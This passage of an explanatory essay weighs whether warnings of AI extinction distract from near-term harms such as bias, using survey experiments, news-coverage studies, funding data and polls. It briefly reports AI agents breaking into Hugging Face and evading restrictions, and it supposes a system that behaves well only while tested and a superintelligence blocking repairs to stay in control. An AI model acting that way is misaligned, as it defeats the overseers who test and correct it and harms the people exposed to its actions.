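Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) offer a more careful version of this argument in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. They argue that what counts as the worst case depends partly on culture. In the one they describe, rich countries and their companies write the rules for AI and everyone else has to live under them, which they find more realistic than rogue superintelligence.

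One reply is that extinction would kill disadvantaged people along with everyone else. Gebru and colleagues link the fear of extinction to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and to hopes for trillions of digital people. But if Hubinger is right about the timescale, nearly all the victims would be people who are alive now, as the victims of near-term harms are.

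Some researchers concerned with poorer countries want those countries to take extreme risks seriously. Abungu argues for this directly in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) adds that the path to a dangerous, misaligned AI might run through a country in the global South, whose government could then help to block it.

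Segun and colleagues discuss immediate and remote risks together and propose an African AI Safety Institute. They worry that powerful countries' focus on technical safety will push socio-economic harms aside, and they found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. This supports giving African governments and researchers more influence, but it doesn't establish which risk they should put first, and Segun and colleagues evidently expect them to want to cover both.

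### Powerful machines and the companies behind them

Gebru and colleagues also object that talk of "powerful digital minds" misplaces responsibility, writing that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." People who think of a chatbot as a mind may blame it when it gives a child dangerous advice, even though people at a company chose its training data, released it and decided who could use it.

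The defendants in Garcia's case argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims. The judge, Anne Conway, was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Moen reports that she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects, such as an alleged lack of age verification, rather than from the ideas expressed in it. This matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. The settlement left open whether the output was speech.

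The critics also complain that extinction warnings make the companies look good, since a chief executive who says a product might end the world is also saying that it is immensely powerful, which may appeal to investors. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that such warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for a similar charge, that stories of an AI takeover distract from the economic and computing power a few companies already hold.

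Suspicion of this kind is older than ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars generally blamed the extreme stories about AI, both hopeful and frightening, on journalists, science-fiction writers and big technology companies looking for attention. The interviews can't show that the scholars were right about the companies' motives.

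There are good reasons to doubt that flattery explains much. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* observes that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. It finds no evidence that extinction warnings caused the boom in AI investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and increased the worry. Many signers of the 2023 extinction statement were academics and others without AI executives' financial interests, and even a self-serving warning can be true. A focus on the present can also be convenient for a company. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention.

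The point about responsibility is stronger, but it applies to how people word extinction warnings more than to whether they should give them. "AI could kill us all" leaves out who would have built it, but Coxon accused two companies by name. People also need some way to describe software that takes steps nobody told it to take. The eight states call such agents "rogue" and still hold OpenAI responsible for them in their lawsuit.

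### Preparing for later problems

The critics' last argument should appeal even to people who fear extinction. Regulators and courts build expertise over years by handling real cases. An agency that has audited hiring software, obtained a company's training records and punished it for hiding incidents would be better prepared for a far more dangerous system. Gebru and colleagues want companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, which would help in addressing both near-term harms and extinction risks.

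In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, because it would depend on them for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Before then, they say, humanity would have many chances to change course. They conclude that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on "tangible and pressing challenges", without needing to make extinction a global priority.

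The October 2026 lawsuits are a small example of old institutions adapting. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe, and they rely on consumer-protection law, which long predates chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix note that the same complaints cover suicide, bad medical advice, children's data and agents that commit computer crimes. If the states win, they will have a legal tool that also works against more dangerous agents, though no court has ruled yet. Brauner and Chan take the danger of extinction seriously in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, and they also think that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent it.

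This preparation may have limits. An audit for bias, which compares a system's decisions about different groups of people, wouldn't catch a system that behaves well only while engineers are testing it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* similarly argues that removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk. Courts are also slow, and they usually act after someone has been hurt. Garcia's case took almost two years to end in a settlement, with no finding on whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

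Checkpoints also help only if somebody recognises them and is able to stop. Recognising them requires research on how AI could escape control, which Richards and colleagues would not make a priority. Stopping may be even harder, given the competitive pressure that *Pacing the Frontier* describes.

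## The case for treating the two together

If auditing hiring software can prepare a regulator for far more dangerous systems, the two concerns may not be rivals. Some researchers were saying so years before ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described AI experts as split into "presentist" and "futurist" factions and thought their dispute was the wrong thing to focus on. Price also wants an inclusive approach, although most of his argument is about extinction.

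In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake, mainly because what people decide now limits what they can decide later. The research laboratories pursue, the policies governments adopt and the partnerships they form over privacy or bias could all affect how the world copes with much more capable systems. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also think people working on present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

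This is a good reason for the two groups to read each other's work, but it doesn't help a government choose between two projects when it can afford only one. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, come closer to addressing that problem by borrowing from corporate risk management. Companies often plot their risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as almost certain but lower in impact. A company should match its effort to the size of each risk, and plan its responses together so that they don't undermine each other.

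Their example is a chemical company that has to worry both about spills today and about whether its carbon-heavy business has a future. If two executives raise these problems at the same meeting, it would make no sense to dismiss either one as a distraction. Putting a risk on the grid also doesn't commit anyone to drastic action, because a company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it.

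However, the camps disagree about where extinction belongs on the grid. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would move it well away from the "unlikely" end, and Bender would probably leave it off. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics see the exercise as political, because choosing which risks to discuss gives power to the people who raise them. Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

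For critics like these, Sætra and Danaher suggest an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea they take from Stix and Maas's *Bridging the gap*. The term comes from law and means that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears discrimination could both support a law requiring audits of algorithms without discussing the probability of an AI catastrophe.

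### How small harms could add up to collapse

These proposals treat extinction and near-term harms as separate dangers that share some remedies. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks they may be the same danger at different stages. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends humanity or ruins its future, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

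Her main illustration is set in 2040, and goes roughly like this:

1. For years, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have been wearing away people's trust in the news and in each other. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI trading has made markets unstable, and criminals have hijacked huge numbers of household devices.
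2. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people in the dark.
3. The blackouts crash the already fragile financial markets.
4. Protests and riots break out. People no longer know whom to believe, so false stories spread and get in the way of restoring order.
5. AI errors that hardly mattered in normal times get worse in the chaos, and hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
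6. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

This scenario doesn't require a superintelligence. If it is plausible, people who fight disinformation or protect power grids are also reducing existential risk. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should study how social harms compound as seriously as they study superintelligence.

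The last step is much harder to believe than the early ones. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a local crisis can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. Her reply shows how a shock can spread, but not that the survivors couldn't rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic.

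*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this missing step explicit. For its catastrophe route, the probability of an existential outcome is *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding a permanent loss after it. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of recovery is 95%, the existential risk is 0.5%. Raising the chance of recovery to 99% cuts that risk to 0.1%, even though the catastrophe is as likely as before. Anyone who calls a gradual collapse existential therefore has to explain what would make recovery impossible. The example also shows how much preparing for recovery could reduce existential risk.

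In a second route, people slowly hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the two routes can reinforce each other, because institutions that depend on AI may be worse at preventing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe may push people to hand over more decisions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) looks for the beginnings of such a process in everyday conversations with chatbots, whose influence could build up through repetition and feedback. Harms of this kind get less attention because they involve no single dramatic event. They may still be serious, although the fact that they are hard to see is not evidence of this.

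Kasirzadeh's approach also has a drawback for people who put near-term harms first. She grants that many social harms have no existential implications. The false arrest of Robert Williams probably had none, and it was still a serious wrong. If governments ranked harms by how much they contribute to a possible collapse, cases like his could end up near the bottom.

### Would people just let it happen?

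In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He examines Kasirzadeh's story and "gradual disempowerment", a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. In both, feedback only makes matters worse. Mass unemployment, for example, weakens society but never produces a political movement strong enough to change how companies use AI.

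People have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and some protesters have gone on hunger strike against AI development. Jedlička adds that countries would respond differently. The European Union has strong worker protections and China's government tightly controls its companies, so each might slow or redirect AI in ways the United States would not.

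Jedlička calls the most extreme form of such a reaction a "social singularity", in which people come to expect superintelligence and their response changes the course of AI before superintelligence arrives. The uproar over Coxon's posts may be a small example. Within days, Amodei was calling for slower progress.

This is a strong objection to treating any one gradual scenario as a forecast, but a weaker reason for reassurance. The machine-breakers mostly lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. Kasirzadeh's story includes riots, which speed up the collapse. Resistance could lead to better laws or to more chaos, depending on whether institutions can respond to it. Jedlička also concedes that a gradual decline could last a long time before any revolt interrupted it, and warns that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another.

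### Putting resilience first

Kapoor and Narayanan, who had earlier dismissed p(doom) estimates as guesses, have since set out an approach that relies heavily on institutions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes two common mistakes. The first is to believe that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to changing society. The paper attributes this belief to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. The second, made by people who understand those obstacles well, is to treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to keep AI from disturbing them.

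The "missing quadrant" describes people who expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations can change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Enthusiasts ignore the trials and defenders of the status quo only mention them, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to know how regulators could make testing faster while keeping it safe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they considered "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

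Their main proposal on risk is societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so society can't depend on every developer making its models safe or on keeping them out of the wrong hands. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, resilience would include power grids that engineers can restart by hand and hospitals that can work without a network. These would be worth having whether the attacker was a criminal, a hostile state or a rogue AI.

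But the obstacles that slow down AI's benefits may not slow down its harms. A hospital takes years to adopt a new system, whereas OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone there having to adopt them. Resilience also depends on people having time to make repairs, and a superintelligence that wanted to stay in control would try to prevent that.

### Incident reports, bias audits and a pause

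Whether the two concerns go together depends on the measure, and incident reporting probably serves both best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system through which developers and users report harm after a model's release, and cites the systems US agencies already run for vaccine side effects, vehicle defects and cyberattacks. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) includes discrimination, rights violations, cyberattacks and power-grid failures among the incidents such a system should cover. The same database could record Mobley's complaint about hiring software and the break-in at Hugging Face.

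The incident reports most relevant to extinction risk would be those about near misses, because no one would survive to report an extinction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the public AI Incident Database includes events in which AI "very nearly caused" harm. Such reports could show regulators that AI agents were getting around their restrictions more often. They would help much less if a dangerous system behaved well until it was too powerful for people to stop.

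Even this shared measure can favour some harms over others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six hurdles between a harm and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the remaining cases got past each hurdle, fewer than 2% would be included. Sudden, dramatic harms to well-off English speakers have the best chance of inclusion, and bias cases have a lower chance. Another public collection defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which is a poor fit for the slow erosion that Kasirzadeh describes.

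Better reporting rules could fix some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests extending the European Union's reporting duty to every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.

A bias audit mainly helps reduce near-term harms. If it showed that hiring software was unfairly rejecting older applicants, it could help thousands of people find work. Its main value for reducing extinction risk is the experience the auditors gain.

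A pause on training more powerful models has the opposite limitation. It could give researchers time to work on controlling superintelligence, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time. But police could keep using the face-recognition software they already had, and people could keep making sexual images of children with existing models. A pause might delay some future job losses, but it would do little for people AI is already harming.

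### Competing for the same money and time

Two compatible aims can still compete for resources. A regulator with twenty investigators can't assign all of them to both hiring software and escaped AI agents. Sætra and Danaher quote the computer scientist Mark Riedl's worry that research money and attention are limited. They reply that the two sides could discuss how scarce these are, and might even work together to pass a law covering both sides' concerns while there was political interest in AI. The European Union's AI Act covers both. But legislators often have to drop parts of a bill to pass it, and the two sides would probably want to keep different parts.

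Kasirzadeh proposes centralised control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and a network of separate bodies to watch for harms building up in each part of society. A government that adopted her plan would still have to pay for both.

Groups that take both concerns seriously still have priorities. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organisation, says it takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously. But in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) ask people to concentrate on accountability rather than "AGI and Longtermist Abstractions".

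Researchers also have to decide how closely the two fields should work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses data on research networks to document the divide between them, and proposes shared programmes and venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways of handling it: open confrontation, ignoring each other, working side by side on separate problems, and "critical bridging", in which the fields look for problems they share. They prefer critical bridging. That approach makes sense for incident reporting, where each field needs information that the other has. Working side by side may be enough for bias audits and research on controlling superintelligence, and it would take less coordination.

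### Where the camps part

People in the two camps may also disagree about less than they think. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show, had said about AI risk up to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk, jobs, and human relationships. For each pair with conflicting conclusions, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement.

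| What they disagreed about | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. The figure for values in the last column is a share of all disagreements, not only root ones, and it comes from a small sample.

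About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk were about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Disagreements about relationships with chatbots were different. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that chatbots can make people less lonely, but doubted that a chatbot's company has the same value as a person's.

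The main limit of the study by Koçak and colleagues is that it compared optimists with pessimists about the same risk, rather than people who put extinction first with people who put near-term harms first. The people interviewed were all guests on one technology podcast, who are not a cross-section of the debate, and the interviews ended before the incidents of summer 2026. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements.

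Their results still suggest where those two camps disagree. Marcus calls extinction a fantasy and Hubinger puts its probability above 10%, but their dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, and new evidence could in principle bring them closer. Mitchell's claim that ignoring present harms is a privilege concerns whom to help first, which a better forecast would not settle. Two people could agree on every probability in this debate and still disagree about how to weigh a certain injustice to a few against a small chance of death for everyone.

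Much of the dispute over extinction warnings is about their effects, which researchers can study. Experiments suggest that people can worry about extinction and near-term harms at once, but this doesn't by itself show that journalists and legislators can attend to both. It also matters what the public believes about each danger, how highly people rank it, which messages persuade them to act, and whether they trust the people giving the warnings.

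## Whether extinction warnings distract from near-term harms

The distraction hypothesis has at least three versions. The first is that people who read that AI could end humanity become less worried about wrongful arrests or faked images. The second is that extinction stories might take news coverage away from near-term harms. The third is that institutions such as foundations and regulators might move money and staff from near-term harms to extinction. Researchers have tested the claim about individuals well, the one about news only indirectly, and the one about institutions hardly at all.

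Critics don't always make clear what kind of distraction they mean. In an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse. But he feared that a panic about extinction would leave no room to discuss anything else, such as how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. That is mainly a claim about public conversation, and he gave no figures to support it. Lennard (2026) made a similar charge in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the week after Coxon's posts, and named data centres and AI weapons as the neglected subjects.

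### What people worry about

The best evidence on individuals comes from three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. Each of the 10,800 participants took part in only one study.

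In each study, one group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its near-term harms, and a third about its benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with their opening lines, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style or slant.

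Participants then rated statements about what AI might do, on up to three measures:

- Capability was how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem.
- Likelihood was how likely they thought the problem was to occur within ten years.
- Impact was how significant they thought it would be if it did occur.

Study 1 asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so Study 2 asked about those two separately. Study 3 asked about all three.

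The extinction headlines did frighten people a little. They raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of near-term harms should have fallen at the same time. These are the changes in those ratings among people who read the extinction headlines:

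| Rating of near-term harms | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
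| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. Even if all 69 were false, they should expect three or four significant results by luck at that threshold, and if the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one by luck would be about 97%. The adjusted p-values are higher to compensate for this.

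After the adjustment, only one change in the table is significant. It is the rise in Study 1, which is the opposite of distraction.

The result that supports the critics is a 0.42-point fall in participants' ratings of the impact of near-term harms in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 threshold, but that threshold is a convention, and such a narrow miss is a poor reason to dismiss the result. Adjusting p-values also makes real effects easier to miss, and missing one here would favour the conclusion in the paper's title.

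A better reason to doubt the fall is that Study 3 did not replicate it. Study 3 had more participants than Study 2 and asked each of them to rate every statement, rather than one per category. The rating rose by 0.11. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 but not with one of 0.42.

Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat of Study 2, though, because half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were. The gap between the two results is bigger than chance would normally produce, so British readers may have reacted differently. On the impact scale, participants rated existential risks as roughly equal to near-term harms, which suggests that many did not read "significant" as a question about how many people would suffer or die.

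On the other two measures, near-term harms scored clearly higher than existential risks, even among people who had just read about existential risks. The most pressing concerns were bias and other ethical problems, misinformation and job losses.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is not much like months of news coverage. They came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer surveys. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but such people may still follow technology more closely than most. The control group read nothing, so the rise in Study 1 could have come from reading any bad news about AI. The fieldwork also ended two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Extinction headlines can now refer to a real incident, and they may affect readers more strongly than those written in 2024.

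Another limit, which a longer experiment of the same kind would not fix, is that participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas an editor must choose what goes on the front page and a foundation must divide a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

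### What the news covers

The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the Zurich result as evidence about individuals but says it does not settle how agendas are set. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

To show that extinction warnings distract the news media from near-term harms, critics would need evidence that coverage of those harms is lower than it would otherwise have been, and that extinction stories are the reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls for similar evidence at each step of the distraction argument in general, namely that the supposed effect exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it draws attention away from present harms. Content analyses, in which researchers sort large numbers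 of articles by subject, mostly measure only how much coverage each danger gets.

On that point, the figures are not what the critics would lead one to expect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count under several headings:

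| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

In the two years after ChatGPT's release, extinction was a minor theme in stories about what could go wrong with AI. Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk. Mentions of existential risk were most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9% of articles, and least common in Africa.

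These percentages are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, did the sorting. Its average accuracy score was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the human coders. But it caught at least 70% of the existential-risk cases the humans had found. Even if it missed 30% of such cases and flagged none by mistake, their true share would be only about 10%.

A bigger problem is that counting articles doesn't measure their prominence. A warning from Hinton at the top of a newspaper's website counts the same as a short item about privacy further down. The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles, because the researchers couldn't download them.

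Headlines indicate what newspapers emphasise. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and put 37% of them under "impending danger", the largest of their six themes. This figure can't show that doomsday warnings crowded out everything else, as people sometimes take it to, because the theme included robots taking people's jobs as well as Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". The collection also stopped on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, so it missed most of the coverage that followed.

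Roe and Perkins found that the number of AI headlines grew fivefold between January and May. The idea that extinction warnings distract from other harms is most plausible when the total amount of AI coverage is fixed. If newspapers publish five times as much about AI, they can run more stories about extinction without running fewer about bias, and the space may come from subjects unrelated to AI.

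Before ChatGPT, the press also emphasised AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculation. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found this in a study of 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Showing whether coverage changed after 2022 would require comparable figures for the same papers, and the other studies sorted their articles differently. A University of Nottingham blog post from June 2023 found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and existential risk, with a clear rise from about 2017, but it did not count articles on near-term harms for comparison.

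The gloomy tone of North American AI coverage is not good evidence that extinction warnings distract from near-term harms. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the moral of nearly 9,000 AI stories from four regions, and found more caution in North America than in China, India or the Middle East. Much of this caution reflected the general negativity of North American news, since they estimated that an article about AI there had a 33% chance of being negative, against 41% for an article on other subjects. The words that set the region's AI stories apart included "bias", "exploitation" and "greed", which fit warnings about near-term harms, such as Gebru's, better than warnings about extinction, such as Yudkowsky's.

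Readers of different outlets may get different ideas of what AI safety is about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked at 7,893 articles from American outlets with different political leanings. When right-leaning outlets covered the safety and failures of AI systems, they focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with weak guardrails. If extinction stories displace others, the effect may be stronger in some outlets than the averages suggest. But the right-leaning outlets also gave more of their coverage to discrimination and toxic content than any other group, largely because they accused AI of bias against conservatives.

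All these counts stop by October 2024. The evidence for September 2026 is mainly anecdotes from media critics. In *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post*, Kurtz (2026) described a flood of doomsday coverage on Fox News's website. In *BROADCAST BIAS*, Graham (2026), another Fox columnist, complained about the television networks. In the version republished by the radio station WFMD, he noted that NBC's *Today* opened on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" and that ABC's evening news led with the subject the next day.

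Extinction was plainly the main AI story that week, and Mollick's complaint is more plausible for autumn 2026 than for the years Allaham and colleagues studied. But the NBC segment also described the Hugging Face break-in, which had actually happened. A warning about the future can give journalists a reason to explain a present harm, and a count that put each broadcast in a single category would not show this.

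Google search data weakly support the same conclusion. People searched more for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months just before, but less for autonomous weapons. After allowing for general interest in AI, searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to rise along with searches about existential risk. Searches for copyright tended to fall as those about existential risk rose, but copyright covers much more than AI. Most other topics showed no clear link. Something else, such as the release of GPT-4 that March, could have driven several of these searches. Still, it makes sense that extinction warnings would lead more people to search for Bender, since reporters covering them often want a critic to respond.

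### Where money and working time go

In their Noema essay, Blake Richards and colleagues gave the clearest account of how distraction might work in institutions. Institutions, like people, have limited attention, and people take cues from each other about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same issue. They worried that concern about AI extinction would draw attention from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, but the same mechanism could apply to AI's near-term harms. Alarm about extinction could also bring more attention to those harms, for example if it persuades a foundation to take AI seriously for the first time and the foundation then funds work on bias.

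The few available figures come from foundations, and most show funding for near-term harms rising. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it added $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The MacArthur Foundation's grants to AI for the People, another group working on near-term harms, rose from $200,000 in 2021 to $350,000 in 2023, each over two years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but set no timetable.

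These figures are enough to reject the simplest version of the claim, that funding for near-term harms disappeared once extinction warnings became respectable, but not a milder version. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The figures cover a few well-known organisations and provide little information about small ones, university posts or students' choices of what to study. They also end in 2023, before the companies' own warnings of 2026.

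A budget for addressing near-term harms can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without extinction warnings. Climate change raises the same difficulty. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and its share has fallen over the past three decades, though not in poorer countries. Climate campaigning grew over the same period. These trends don't show whether concern about the climate slowed work on air pollution, sped it up because both problems come from burning fuel, or made no difference.

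A proper test of whether extinction warnings distract from near-term harms would compare institutions that took up extinction risk with similar ones that did not, and track how each spent its money and staff time. For governments, the evidence so far is a few agendas. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, because the organisers thought existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That agenda covers only one meeting and doesn't show whether those bodies then did the work.

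Five weeks after Coxon's posts, eight states brought lawsuits against OpenAI that covered children's data as well as rogue agents. This also suggests that the extinction warnings had not distracted the states from harms to children. But lawsuits of that size take a long time to prepare, and the states may have chosen these cases well before September.

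## What the public believes, and how much it matters to them

In several American polls from 2026, the share of people who saw AI as a threat to human survival ranged from 27% to 73%. The lowest figure is from The Argument, an online magazine (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026), and the highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Figures in between came from a question YouGov asks regularly (2026) and a Public First poll for *Politico*, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

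| Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% |
| The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
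| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

### How wording moves the totals

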